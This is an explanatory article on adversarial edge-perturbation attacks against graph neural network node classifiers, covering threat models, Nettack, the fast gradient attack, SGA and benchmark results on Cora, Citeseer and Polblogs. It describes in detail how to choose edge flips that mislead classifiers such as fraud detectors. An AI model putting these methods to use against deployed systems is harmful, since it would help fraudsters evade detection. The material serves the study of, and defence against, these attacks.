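# Adversarial edge perturbation attacks on graph neural networks for node classification

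## What is an edge perturbation attack on a node classifier?

An edge perturbation attack is a deliberate change to a graph's edges that causes a machine-learning model to misclassify some of the graph's nodes. The attacker adds edges, deletes edges, or both, and changes nothing else in the graph. The usual target is a graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that computes a representation of each node from its features and those of its neighbours.

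Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls GNNs the default class of model for relational data and surveys their use in fields including fraud detection, recommendation, drug discovery and traffic forecasting. In some of these fields, people have a motive to cheat. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, gave the example of credit scoring. A model that considers a person's acquaintances will tend to give a good rating to someone connected to many users with high credit, and a fraudster can make new connections on a social network with almost no effort.

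Research on such attacks began in 2018. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, presented Nettack, an algorithm that picks changes to make a classifier mislabel one chosen node. Dai and colleagues published a second approach the same year. Zügner and colleagues noted that pooling evidence from many nodes might make a classifier harder to tamper with than one that classifies each node separately, or might spread the effect of one false edge to many other nodes. In their experiments, a few changes around a node were enough to make the classifier mislabel almost every node they attacked directly.

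### The graph and the classifier

Cora, a citation network, is a standard benchmark for node classification. Each node is a scientific paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper has a feature vector that records which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains, and each belongs to one of seven topics. The task is to predict the topics of the unlabeled papers.

Two matrices hold the data. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually ignore the direction of a citation, so A is symmetric. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per feature.

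Labels are scarce in node classification. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic, which is 140 papers in Cora, or about 5% of the total. Training on a few labelled nodes together with many unlabelled ones is called semi-supervised learning. Their setting is also transductive, meaning that the test papers are in the graph during training, with their words and citations but without their labels. An attacker who edits the edges of an unlabelled paper before training therefore also edits the training data.

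Kipf and Welling introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the model that most attacks take as their victim. With two layers it computes

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ ), where Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2).

The matrix Ã is A plus the identity matrix, which gives every node an edge to itself so that its own features enter the sum. D̃ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for node i is the sum of row i of Ã, which equals the node's number of neighbours plus one. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's vector with a weighted combination of its own vector and those of its neighbours, a step known as message passing. Node j has weight 1/√(D̃ᵢᵢD̃ⱼⱼ) in the sum for node i. If a paper has three citation links and its neighbours also have three each, the paper and its neighbours each get a weight of 1/4. A neighbour with 99 links would get only 1/20.

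W₀ and W₁ are the weight matrices that training adjusts. W₀ maps the word features to a hidden layer, and W₁ maps the hidden layer to one score per class. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns each node's scores into probabilities that add up to one, so Z(v, c) is the probability that node v belongs to class c. Since Â appears twice, a node's prediction depends only on what is within two steps of it in the graph. Training minimises the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, which is the sum of −ln Z(v, y) over all labelled nodes v, where y is the true class of v.

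The edges contribute a great deal to accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compared a two-layer GCN with a two-layer fully connected network, which uses the node features but not the edges. The GCN labelled 79.8% of nodes correctly, and the fully connected network labelled 55.9%.

How near a node is to being misclassified can be read off its classification margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

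m(v) = Z(v, y) − max Z(v, c), the maximum running over all classes c other than y.

If a model gives a paper on neural networks a probability of 0.50 for the right topic, 0.35 for probabilistic methods and 0.15 for everything else, the margin is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. A negative margin means that the node is misclassified, which can happen even without an attack. Some researchers compute the margin from log-probabilities or raw scores, which changes its size but not its sign.

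### What the attacker chooses

In a targeted (or local) attack, the attacker tries to push the margin of a chosen node below zero. Zügner and colleagues divide targeted attacks into direct attacks, which edit edges at the target itself, and influencer attacks, which edit only edges at other nodes. For example, a fraudster might use a few hijacked accounts to change the classification of an account he does not control. In a global (or untargeted) attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy over all test nodes, and any wrong label will do. Some papers use these terms differently. Dai and colleagues call their attacks non-targeted because the attacks do not force a particular wrong label, although for node classification each attack is on a single node.

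Attacks also differ in when the attacker changes the graph. In evasion, the change comes after training, when the weights are fixed. In poisoning, it comes before training, and the model learns from the altered graph. A company that trains a fraud detector once and runs it for a year on a changing network of customers is open to evasion, but if it retrains every week on the latest network, it is open to poisoning.

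Attackers also differ in how much they know. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, set out the usual three levels:

- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, the graph, the features and the training labels, and can compute gradients on the victim itself.
- With grey-box access, he has the training data and labels but not the parameters. He trains a surrogate model of his own, attacks that, and relies on the damage carrying over to the victim.
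- With black-box access, he has neither parameters nor labels. He knows the graph and the features, and may send queries to the model and observe its answers.

Dai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of black-box attacker: one who receives the model's confidence in each prediction, one who receives only the predicted label, and one who may query some nodes but must then attack others without further queries. A grey-box attacker can also know less than the term suggests. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, assume an attacker who knows nothing of the victim model's architecture, weights or outputs, but Jin and colleagues class the method as grey-box because it uses the training labels.

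Finally, the budget Δ is the largest number of edges the attacker may change. Each insertion or deletion, called an edge flip, counts as one change. Budgets are small in targeted attacks. When Zügner and colleagues tested their attack on different classifiers, they set the budget to the target node's degree plus two, because predictions for nodes with many neighbours are harder to change. In global attacks, the budget is often a percentage of all edges. For example, 5% of the edges in Cora is 271 flips. The changes should fool the classifier without altering the correct label, but that condition is much harder to write down, so the budget serves as a rough substitute. Many attacks also set other limits, such as a cap on how far the degree distribution may shift.

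### Evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems

Let f(A, X; θ) be the model's output, with θ standing for all its weights, and let θ(A) be the weights that result from training on graph A:

θ(A) = the θ that minimises the training loss of f(A, X; θ).

Write Φ(A) for the set of all graphs that differ from A by at most Δ flips, and L for the loss that the attacker wants to raise. In a targeted attack L can be the negative of the target's margin; in a global attack it can be the classification error summed over the test nodes. Evasion is then

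maximise L( f(A′, X; θ(A)) ) over all A′ in Φ(A),

and poisoning is

maximise L( f(A′, X; θ(A′)) ) over all A′ in Φ(A).

The formulas for evasion and poisoning differ only in which graph the weights are trained on. In evasion, the weights come from the clean graph, so the attacker only has to search for the altered graph A′ that does the most harm to a fixed function. In poisoning, the weights also depend on A′, which makes the attack a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. The attacker picks a graph, and the effect of that choice is clear only after the victim has trained on it.

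Zügner and colleagues argue that poisoning is the realistic case for this task. Test nodes are part of the training graph, so the model should be retrained when their edges change, and an attack that works only against frozen weights may then fail. They treat evasion as a simpler variant. Their argument is weaker when an operator keeps using an old model on a growing graph, and researchers have continued to study both.

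### Why the search is hard

A graph of n nodes has n(n−1)/2 pairs of nodes, and the attacker can flip any of them. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so there are 3,665,278 possible flips. Only 5,429 of these pairs have an edge, so more than 99.8% of the flips would add one. A budget of two flips allows about 6.7 trillion combinations, and a budget of five allows about 5 × 10³⁰. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that the number of combinations grows on the order of n^(2Δ) for a budget of Δ flips, which rules out trying them all on any graph of interest. A direct attack on one node is far easier to search because it can change only the n − 1 pairs that include the target.

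Gradients are less reliable for attacking graphs than images because edges are discrete. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, and the gradient of the loss shows which slight changes do the most damage, so the attacker can follow it in small steps. In a graph, the attacker can only flip an edge, by adding or removing it. Many attacks still treat the entries of the adjacency matrix A as real numbers and compute the gradient, but that gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change rather than a full flip. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true change in loss after a flip, the two often disagreed, sometimes even in sign.

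In a poisoning attack, the attacker also has to retrain the model with each flip in place to measure its exact effect. Even if training took one second, checking every single flip in Cora would take 42 days, and the best pair of flips might not include the best single flip. Practical attacks therefore approximate by replacing the victim with a simpler model, choosing flips greedily one at a time, or relaxing the edges to continuous values and rounding them at the end.

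### Other ways to tamper with a graph

An attacker can also change features or inject new nodes. A feature attack on a citation network would insert or remove words in a paper's text without changing its citations. Node injection adds fake nodes, such as a spammer's new accounts, and links them to real ones without changing the existing nodes' features or the edges between them. Edge changes have had most of the attention. Of the fourteen entries in Jin and colleagues' table of early attacks, eleven add or delete edges, some alongside feature changes. This focus has some experimental support. When Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack on Cora, changing only edges moved their surrogate model's loss further than changing only features, although combining both was the most powerful.

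### The benchmark graphs

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. The sizes below come from Kipf and Welling for Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, from Zügner and colleagues for Polblogs, and from *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) for ogbn-arxiv.

- Cora is a citation network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, with 1,433 word features and seven classes.
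- Citeseer is a citation network of 3,327 papers and 4,732 links, with 3,703 word features and six classes.
- PubMed is a larger citation network, with 19,717 papers, 44,338 links, 500 features and three classes.
- Polblogs is a network of political blogs from around the 2004 US election, with 1,222 blogs and 16,714 links, which makes it far denser than the citation networks: about 27 links per node, against four in Cora.
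- ogbn-arxiv is a citation network of preprints from the Open Graph Benchmark, with 169,343 nodes, 1,166,243 edges, 128 features and 40 classes.

The last of these offers about 14.3 billion possible flips, and Ngo and colleagues note that it is still small by industry standards. Published figures for what looks like the same dataset are not always comparable. The "Cora" in the Nettack experiments is Cora-ML, a different version, reduced to its largest connected component of 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. For Cora itself, Ngo and colleagues count 5,069 edges and Kipf and Welling count 5,429, so a 5% budget would allow 253 flips in the first paper and 271 in the second.

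## Why can a few changed edges alter a node's label?

A GCN represents each node by a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, so an attacker who can change the edges can change which nodes are averaged. A toy model with no weights or training shows the effect. Each node has one number, and its label is the sign of the mean over itself and its neighbours. A node with the value +0.2 and two neighbours of +1 has a mean of (0.2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.73, so its label is positive. An attacker then links it to nodes with the value −1.

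| Inserted neighbours | Mean | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2/3 = 0.73 | positive |
| 1 | 1.2/4 = 0.30 | positive |
| 2 | 0.2/5 = 0.04 | positive |
| 3 | −0.8/6 = −0.13 | negative |

The third insertion flips the label, although the node's own value and its two real neighbours are unchanged. Each insertion moves the mean less than the one before it (by 0.43, 0.26 and 0.17), because the sum is spread over more nodes. In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar diminishing effect in a real GCN. For one paper in Cora, the best single false link they found lowered the probability of the correct topic by 0.32, the best two by 0.45 and the best three by 0.47.

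### Degree and margin

Suppose a node has the value x and d neighbours of +1, and the attacker inserts k neighbours of −1. The mean is then

(x + d − k) / (1 + d + k),

which turns negative once k exceeds d + x. With x = 0.2, a node with two neighbours needs three insertions and a node with 20 neighbours needs 21. After 20 insertions, the second node still has a mean of 0.2/41, or about 0.005. Each real neighbour is a piece of evidence that the attacker has to cancel, so nodes of low degree are cheap to attack.

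High degree protects a node only if its neighbours agree. In the toy model, the mean represents the classification margin. A node of value +0.2 with ten neighbours of +1 and ten of −1 has a mean of about 0.01, and adding an edge to one more −1 node makes the mean negative. In a citation network, a paper that cites two fields about equally is similarly vulnerable.

A GCN can mislabel a node after an attack even if it had classified that node correctly with a high score. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) used Nettack to attack a Cora-ML node that a GCN had classified correctly with the highest score for its class. The GCN then gave the node a wrong label with a confidence of 0.998. When they let training adjust the weight of each edge in the attacked graph, the GCN gave the right label with a confidence of 0.912. This fits their view that GCNs are vulnerable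 because they rely so heavily on averaging over a node's neighbours in the given graph, but they tested only one node.

The false neighbour's degree also matters, because a GCN gives less weight to neighbours with many links. When a target with two real links gains a false one, the false neighbour gets a weight of 0.29 if it had one link before the attack, but only 0.05 if it had 99. An attacker therefore has more effect by linking the target to a paper with few links.

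### Why insertions do more than deletions

In the toy model, deleting the edge to one of the two real neighbours lowers the mean from 0.73 to 0.60, whereas inserting one edge lowered it to 0.30. Deleting both edges leaves the node with only its own +0.2, so it keeps its label, and the attacker has no more edges to delete.

Deleting a +1 and inserting a −1 lower the sum by the same amount, but insertions give the attacker more options. A typical paper in Cora has about four neighbours to disconnect and about 2,700 other papers to link to, and the attacker can pick the most harmful of these. If one node had the value −3, linking it to the target would bring the mean to (2.2 − 3)/4 = −0.20, and that one edge would flip the label.

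In experiments on real graphs, attacks have mostly added edges. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, ran Nettack on five graphs with a budget of one edge per target. Of the 150 effective changes on Cora, 99.3% were insertions, and on the other four graphs every effective change was an insertion. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports that the strongest attacks found in the study at each budget mostly added edges for every model, including defended ones.

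*Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation* (Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani, 2023) compares inserting edges with deleting them in a global evasion attack. The attack uses GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates which edges a trained model relies on, to pick out important nodes. It then inserts random edges between important nodes of different classes and deletes random edges between those of the same class. On Cora, the GCN misclassified 18.8% of test nodes before the attack, 35.5% when insertions outnumbered deletions, and 30.4% when deletions outnumbered insertions. On Citeseer, the corresponding figures were 28.3%, 51.7% and 39.6%.

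The runs dominated by insertions changed the total number of edges by less than 5%, while the others changed it by much more. This net change understates the number of flips in a mixed attack because insertions and deletions cancel out. The experiment is therefore better evidence that insertions are stronger than it is for the size of their advantage. Chanda and colleagues point to the make-up of the graphs as a reason. About 81% of the edges in Cora join papers on the same topic, so an attacker must delete many of them to do much damage, while a few new links between topics greatly increase the small number already there.

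### How distant edges reach the target

With a second layer, the attacker can change a node's label without changing any of that node's edges. Suppose the two real neighbours in the toy model have no other links, and every node averages twice. After the first round, the target's value is 0.73 and each neighbour's is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60. After the second round, the target's value is (0.73 + 0.60 + 0.60)/3 = 0.64.

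If the attacker links a −1 node to one of the target's neighbours, that neighbour's first-round value drops to (1 + 0.2 − 1)/3 = 0.07, and the target's final value drops to (0.73 + 0.07 + 0.60)/3 = 0.47. Linking the −1 node directly to the target would instead lower the final value to 0.28.

An attacker needs more changes to flip a label through distant edges. In the two-round model, three insertions at the target still flip its label. An attacker working only through the target's neighbours needs seven, and must divide them between the two neighbours, because no number of −1 nodes at just one of them would be enough. Zhu and colleagues proved more generally that, for a two-layer linear GNN on a homophilous graph, changing an edge at the target raises the attacker's loss more than changing a longer path to it.

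The evidence does not show that deeper GNNs are easier to attack, although each added layer extends the attacker's reach by one step. *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two-layer and eight-layer GNNs under the same attacks, and the deeper model was more accurate in almost half of the cases. The difference was clearest for Metattack, the poisoning method that Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019.

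### Why attackers join dissimilar nodes

In the toy model, the harmful neighbours are those with the opposite sign, which correspond to papers on another topic in a citation network. Most benchmark graphs are homophilous, which means that connected nodes tend to share a label. The homophily ratio h, the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class, is 0.80 for Cora and 0.74 for Citeseer. On such a graph, a GCN can use a node's neighbours as evidence of that node's class, but a link to a node of another class provides evidence for the wrong label.

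In one case, Wu and colleagues used Nettack to attack a paper in Cora-ML that had three neighbours. They measured how alike two papers are by their Jaccard similarity, the number of words that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. Nettack deleted the target's link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. Nettack could also change words in this test, but it changed none. Some defences use this tendency to link dissimilar nodes to filter out suspicious edges.

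Zhu and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in a simplified setting. They assumed a two-layer linear GNN that takes unweighted means over neighbourhoods, node features that are a noisy indicator of class, and the same class mix in every neighbourhood. If such a graph is homophilous, a single edge change raises the attacker's loss only if it makes the target's surroundings more heterophilous, either by adding a link or path to a node of another class or by removing one to a node of the same class. The converse does not hold, since many changes that reduce homophily do little harm.

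### What changes under heterophily

In a heterophilous graph, most edges join nodes of different classes, so joining dissimilar nodes is not always the best attack. With two layers, a new neighbour contributes the average over itself and its own neighbours. Suppose a positive node (+1) has ten neighbours that are all negative (−1). Its first-round average is (1 − 10)/11 = −0.82, so linking it to a positive target pulls the target towards the negative class, even though both nodes are positive. If the new neighbour had only a few neighbours, its own +1 would count for more and the link would help the target.

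The second theorem from Zhu and colleagues makes the same distinction by degree. If either the target or the new neighbour has a low degree, harmful changes still increase heterophily. If both have high degrees and h is low enough, only changes that reduce heterophily do harm. For example, in a graph with five classes and a target of degree 20, this reversal requires the new neighbour to have a degree of at least 6. If the neighbour also has degree 20, h must be below 0.12, compared with about 0.20 under random wiring.

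In their experiments, the attacker hardly ever entered that region. They ran Nettack on FB100, a social network with two classes and an h of 0.53, and on a sample of a patent network with five classes and an h of 0.13. Nearly all the false neighbours had a degree of 1 or 2, and none had a degree above 5. Only 50% of the effective insertions on FB100 and 65% of those on the patent network joined nodes whose true labels differed, but all of them joined nodes for which a GCN had predicted different labels on the clean graph. The attacked model doesn't have access to the true class of an unlabelled neighbour, so a node that resembles another class can do as much damage as a node that belongs to it.

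### The spectral account

These edges also change the singular values of the adjacency matrix A. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each weighted by a singular value. In a graph with clear communities, the patterns with large values describe the communities, and the many patterns with small values describe finer detail. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) credits Entezari and colleagues with observing that Nettack alters the small singular values. *DeepRobust* (2020) also reports that Nettack's changes fall mainly on these values.

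A small graph shows why this might happen. Take two separate groups of five nodes, with every pair inside a group linked. Each group gives the adjacency matrix one singular value of 4 and four of 1. The squares of all the singular values add up to twice the number of edges, here 40, so adding an edge raises this total by 2. How the individual singular values change depends on where the edge is added.

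- An edge between the two groups changes the large values from 4 and 4 to 4.24 and 3.83. Among the small values, one rises from 1 to 1.83 and another falls from 1 to 0.24.
- Deleting an edge inside a group lowers that group's large value from 4 to 3.65. Among its small values, one rises from 1 to 1.65 and another falls to 0.

In relative terms, adding a link between communities barely changes the large values but greatly changes two of the small ones. The deletion also changes the small values, but it weakens the main community pattern more. If an attacker mostly adds links between classes, much of the attack's effect will therefore appear in the small values.

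This describes what an attack leaves behind but does not explain why the label changes. *DefenseVGAE* found that a defence that discards the small values does not always perform well on clean data, which suggests that they hold information the classifier needs as well as false edges.

### Which edges are critical?

Researchers also change edges to improve a GNN's accuracy, which is called graph data augmentation. Liu and colleagues asked why changing edges can either help or harm. They treated augmentation and attack as one optimisation problem, finding the graph that minimises the cross-entropy loss and differs from the original by a set number of edges. The loss uses the true labels for augmentation and wrong labels for an attack. Attackers also tend to change fewer edges because they want to stay unnoticed, whereas some augmentation methods remove more than half of all edges.

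The researchers then built the Edge Priority Detector, a tool that ranks edges by homophily to attack or augment a graph. It attacks by adding edges between classes and removing edges within them, and augments by doing the reverse. They applied it only to the training part of each graph. The accuracy of a GCN changed as follows.

| Graph | Original | After augmentation | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
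| Cora | 81.7% | 82.2% | 80.1% |
| Citeseer | 70.6% | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| PubMed | 79.4% | 79.9% | 76.7% |

All the changes go in the expected direction, but they are small. Whether an edge crosses a class boundary seems to determine whether it helps or harms, but it seems to be a much weaker predictor of how strongly.

A second version of the tool first removes bridges, which are edges whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two. This leaves more nodes with few edges, which are easier to attack. Against DAGNN, a GNN that adjusts how much each node takes from its neighbours, the first version lowered accuracy on Citeseer from 75.3% to 73.8%, and the second lowered it to 64.1%. On Cora, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.4% with the first version and to 83.2% with the second. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger drops to removing bridges, but some of the difference may come from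 changing more edges, since the bridges are removed in addition to the main changes.

Fang and colleagues tried to measure the harm of each individual edge. They defined the noise of a false link between a target u and another node v as

noise(u, v) = DIS(u, v) / √((|N(u)| + 1)(|N(v)| + 1)),

where |N| is the number of a node's neighbours, counting itself. The denominator gives the weight that the link will have in a GCN, so a low-degree v scores higher. DIS is the dissimilarity of the two nodes, the cross-entropy between the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN gives them. With two classes and a target at 0.9 and 0.1, a node at 0.01 and 0.99 has a dissimilarity of 4.1, and one at 0.4 and 0.6 has only 0.9. A node that the surrogate confidently places in another class thus counts as far noisier than a doubtful one.

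To test the measure, they attacked 1,000 test nodes in each of three graphs in an evasion setting. They only inserted links, with a budget equal to the target's degree. Their simplest attack inserted the links with the highest noise. A second attack shortlisted the noisiest links, five times as many as the budget allowed, and repeatedly inserted the one that most lowered the correct class's probability. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN then misclassified.

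| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest noise | 74.7% | 62.2% | 90.7% |
| Noise shortlist, then probability | 93.6% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| Nettack | 90.4% | 83.4% | 96.8% |

For a target with four neighbours in Cora, the shortlist contains 20 of about 2,480 possible links. The shortlist attack still beat Nettack, which considers almost all of them, so many of the links the formula selects are evidently critical edges. The formula is less good at ordering them, as the results for noise alone show. The comparison favours the shortlist attack because its surrogate was a GCN, like the victim, while Nettack used SGC, a GCN without the nonlinear step between layers. When the victim was an SGC model on Cora, Nettack succeeded on 92.8% of targets and the shortlist attack on 87.4%.

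The false neighbours that the shortlist attack chose had an average degree of 1.66 in Cora and 1.15 in PubMed, compared with 4.08 and 4.50 across the whole graphs. Almost none shared the target's class. Only 31% of those in Cora belonged to the class that the model ranked second for the target, although that might seem the easiest wrong label to produce. The shortlist partly builds in this preference for low-degree, dissimilar nodes, but Zhu and colleagues found the same preference in Nettack, which does not use the noise formula. Fang and colleagues limited their analysis to homophilous graphs and caution that it may not apply to heterophilous ones.

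## How does an attacker choose edges to misclassify one node?

The noise formula from Fang and colleagues identifies harmful edges by dissimilarity and degree. Most targeted attacks instead use a trained model to estimate how much each edge flip would worsen the prediction for the target. They differ in how they estimate this and in which flips they skip to save time.

### The fast gradient attack

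Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, introduced one of the simplest methods, the fast gradient attack (FGA). The attacker trains a GCN on the clean graph, fixes its weights and measures the loss at the target t alone, Lₜ = −ln Z(t, y), where y is the target's correct class. He then repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢⱼ = ∂Lₜ/∂Aᵢⱼ for every pair of nodes, and average gᵢⱼ with gⱼᵢ because the graph is undirected.
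2. Discard the pairs where the helpful change is impossible. A positive gradient calls for an insertion, so it is useless if the edge already exists. A negative gradient calls for a deletion, so it is useless if there is no edge.
3. Flip the remaining pair with the largest absolute gradient.
4. Return to the first step with the altered graph.

The ranking rests on a first-order approximation, which Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, write as

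ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ) · Mᵢⱼ,

where Mᵢⱼ is +1 for an insertion and −1 for a deletion. Every flip has size one, so the permissible pair with the largest absolute gradient also promises the largest rise in loss. One pass of backpropagation gives the gradient for all pairs, which spares the attacker from testing flips one at a time.

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of the attack: a direct one, an indirect one that leaves the target's own edges unchanged, and an unlimited one that may change any edge. They attacked 20 random nodes per class with up to 20 edge flips each, and retrained the victim model on the altered graph. The table shows the share of targets that a GCN then misclassified, with the average number of flips in brackets. A failed attack counts as 20 flips.

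| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA, unlimited | 100% (2.5) | 100% (3.5) | 88% (8.4) |
| FGA, direct | 100% (3.2) | 100% (3.9) | 86% (8.8) |
| FGA, indirect | 88% (6.8) | 91% (7.7) | 26% (17.6) |
| Nettack | 93% (6.1) | 88% (6.9) | 83% (11.9) |

Access to the whole graph reduced the number of flips per target by less than one compared with the direct version. On Polblogs, where nodes have many more neighbours, the indirect version mostly failed. Even the direct version succeeded on only 45% of the 40 best-connected blogs.

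### Why a gradient can mislead

FGA estimates the effect of adding a link by scaling up the effect of a very weak one. But strengthening a link also raises the degrees of the two nodes it joins, which lowers its weight in a GCN. For a target with two links, the gradient predicts a weight of 0.41 for a new neighbour that had one link, but the actual weight is 0.29. For a new neighbour that had 99 links, the predicted weight is 0.058 and the actual weight is 0.050. The gradient overstates the weight by 41% for the low-degree neighbour but only 16% for the high-degree one, so FGA can rank candidate links in the wrong order.

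The gradient can even have the wrong sign. In the toy model with two rounds of averaging, suppose the target has the value −1 and is linked to two nodes with the value +1, which have no other links. The target's final value is 0.111, so its label is positive. Adding a link of strength 0.01 to an unconnected node with the value +0.5 raises the final value slightly, to 0.113. FGA would therefore reject this insertion, although a full link lowers the final value to 0.031. At full strength, the target's own −1 enters the new neighbour's average in the first round and returns to the target in the second, but this effect is negligible when the link is very weak.

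### How Nettack scores an edge

Nettack avoids this error by calculating what each whole flip does to a simpler model. Zügner and colleagues remove the ReLU step from a two-layer GCN, so that the two weight matrices multiply into a single matrix W:

Z′ = softmax( Â² X W ).

The attacker trains this surrogate on the clean graph and then keeps W fixed. This makes the product XW a constant table, with one row per node and one column per class, of scores computed from each node's own features. The target's row of Â² holds the weight of every node within two steps. Multiplying that row by the table gives the target's class scores, so an edge flip affects those scores only by changing that row.

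For a target v₀ with correct class y, Nettack tries to raise

Lₛ = max [Â²XW](v₀, c) − [Â²XW](v₀, y), the maximum running over all classes c other than y.

Lₛ is the classification margin in raw scores with its sign reversed, so the surrogate mislabels the target when Lₛ is positive. Softmax can be left out because it does not change the difference between two log-probabilities. The score of a candidate edge e is Lₛ after flipping e.

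Recomputing Â² for every candidate would be slow, but each flip changes little of it. Write aᵤᵥ for the entries of A, and dᵤ for the number of neighbours of u plus one. For two different nodes u and v,

[Â²]ᵤᵥ = ( aᵤᵥ/dᵤ + aᵤᵥ/dᵥ + Σₖ aᵤₖaₖᵥ/dₖ ) / √(dᵤdᵥ).

The first two terms are present if u and v are neighbours, and the sum runs over the neighbours they share. Flipping the edge between m and n changes only that edge and the degrees of m and n, so only the terms for k = m and k = n can change in the sum. Nettack multiplies the old entry by the old square root, replaces the terms that changed and divides by the new square root. The work per entry does not depend on the size of the graph.

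For example, suppose u and v are not neighbours, have three links each, and share one neighbour that also has three links. The entry is (1/4)/4 = 0.0625. If the shared neighbour gains a link to another node, its term drops from 1/4 to 1/5 and the entry drops to 0.05.

### The greedy loop

In each round, Nettack lists the edge flips the attacker is allowed to make and drops any that would shift the graph's degree distribution too far. It scores the rest, makes the flip with the highest score and repeats the process on the altered graph until it has used the budget. If the attacker may also change features, Nettack scores those changes too and makes whichever change scores highest.

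A direct attack has at most n − 1 candidate edges per round, while the running time of an influencer attack grows with the number of nodes whose edges the attacker can change. Zügner and colleagues used five random neighbours of the target as these nodes in their influencer attacks.

Nettack chooses all its edge changes before the victim trains on the altered graph. It avoids the bilevel problem of poisoning by attacking a surrogate model with fixed weights, so the attack succeeds only if the changes still cause the misclassification after the victim learns new weights.

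The loop is also greedy, so it can miss two flips that would work well together but look weak separately. Dang and colleagues faced a related problem in 2026 when they adapted FGA to distort a GNN's confidence without changing its predicted labels. Choosing the best edge at each step could trap the search in a local optimum, so they used beam search, which keeps several partly altered graphs as candidates.

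### Nettack's original results

In their 2018 experiments, Zügner and colleagues labelled 20% of the nodes, using half for training and half for validation. For each of five random splits, they picked 40 test nodes that the surrogate model had classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random. The attacker's budget of changes was the target node's degree plus two, and they trained every victim model on the altered graph.

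One of the victims was DeepWalk, which learns a vector for each node from random walks on the graph and uses neither node features nor graph convolutions. A logistic regression then predicts each node's class from its vector. The attacks on DeepWalk changed only edges, whereas Nettack could also change features when the victim was a GCN. The table gives the share of targets that each victim still classified correctly.

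| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML | GCN, Polblogs | DeepWalk, Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 82% | 93% | 63% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Gradient method, direct | 3% | 10% | 41% | 37% |
| Random insertions, direct | 61% | 46% | 36% | 30% |
| Nettack, influencer | 67% | 59% | 86% | 91% |

Because the attack also worked on DeepWalk, which has little in common with the surrogate, the altered edges evidently damaged the graph's information about the target's class, not just a GCN's ability to use it. The attack transferred less well to Column Network, another GNN, which still classified 17% of targets correctly on Cora-ML and 47% on Polblogs after the direct attack.

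On Polblogs, the gradient method did worse than linking the target to random nodes of another class. Zügner and colleagues attribute this to using gradients, which describe small changes, to estimate the effect of flipping a whole edge. However, Chen and colleagues found that their gradient attack, FGA, needed fewer flips than Nettack on all three graphs. FGA took its gradients from a GCN, the same type of model as the victim, and did not have to preserve the degree distribution. Neither comparison isolates how much the gradient approximation weakens an attack.

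High-degree nodes were almost as easy to misclassify as the rest. After the attack, the victim model correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five links and 5% of those with 100 or more. But the budget grew with degree, so the attacker could make up to 102 changes when targeting a node with 100 links. Ngo and colleagues also argue that choosing targets mainly by margin underrepresents high-degree nodes, which makes attacks look stronger.

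The attacker did not need to see the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only the part of Cora-ML nearest the target and trained its surrogate model there. With 10% of the graph, the direct attack still did significant damage, though it needed more changes than with the full graph. The influencer attack needed about 75% of the graph to succeed.

### Searching only around the target

In each round of a direct attack, Nettack scores up to n − 1 candidate edges, which becomes slow on large graphs. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proposed the simplified gradient-based attack (SGA), which searches a small subgraph instead. Its surrogate is SGC, the same linear model that Nettack uses. SGC's prediction for the target depends only on nodes within two steps of it, so the subgraph of those nodes is enough to compute the prediction exactly.

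SGA can delete edges in that subgraph, but most insertions would link the target to a node outside it. SGA therefore considers links to nodes of the class that the surrogate ranks second for the target. It computes the gradient for each of these links and keeps one node for each flip in the budget. This shortcut excludes many harmful links, since most of the false neighbours that Fang and colleagues' shortlist attack chose in Cora belonged to other classes.

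SGA then makes the allowed flip with the largest gradient. If a new neighbour brings other nodes within two steps of the target, SGA adds them to the subgraph. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats.

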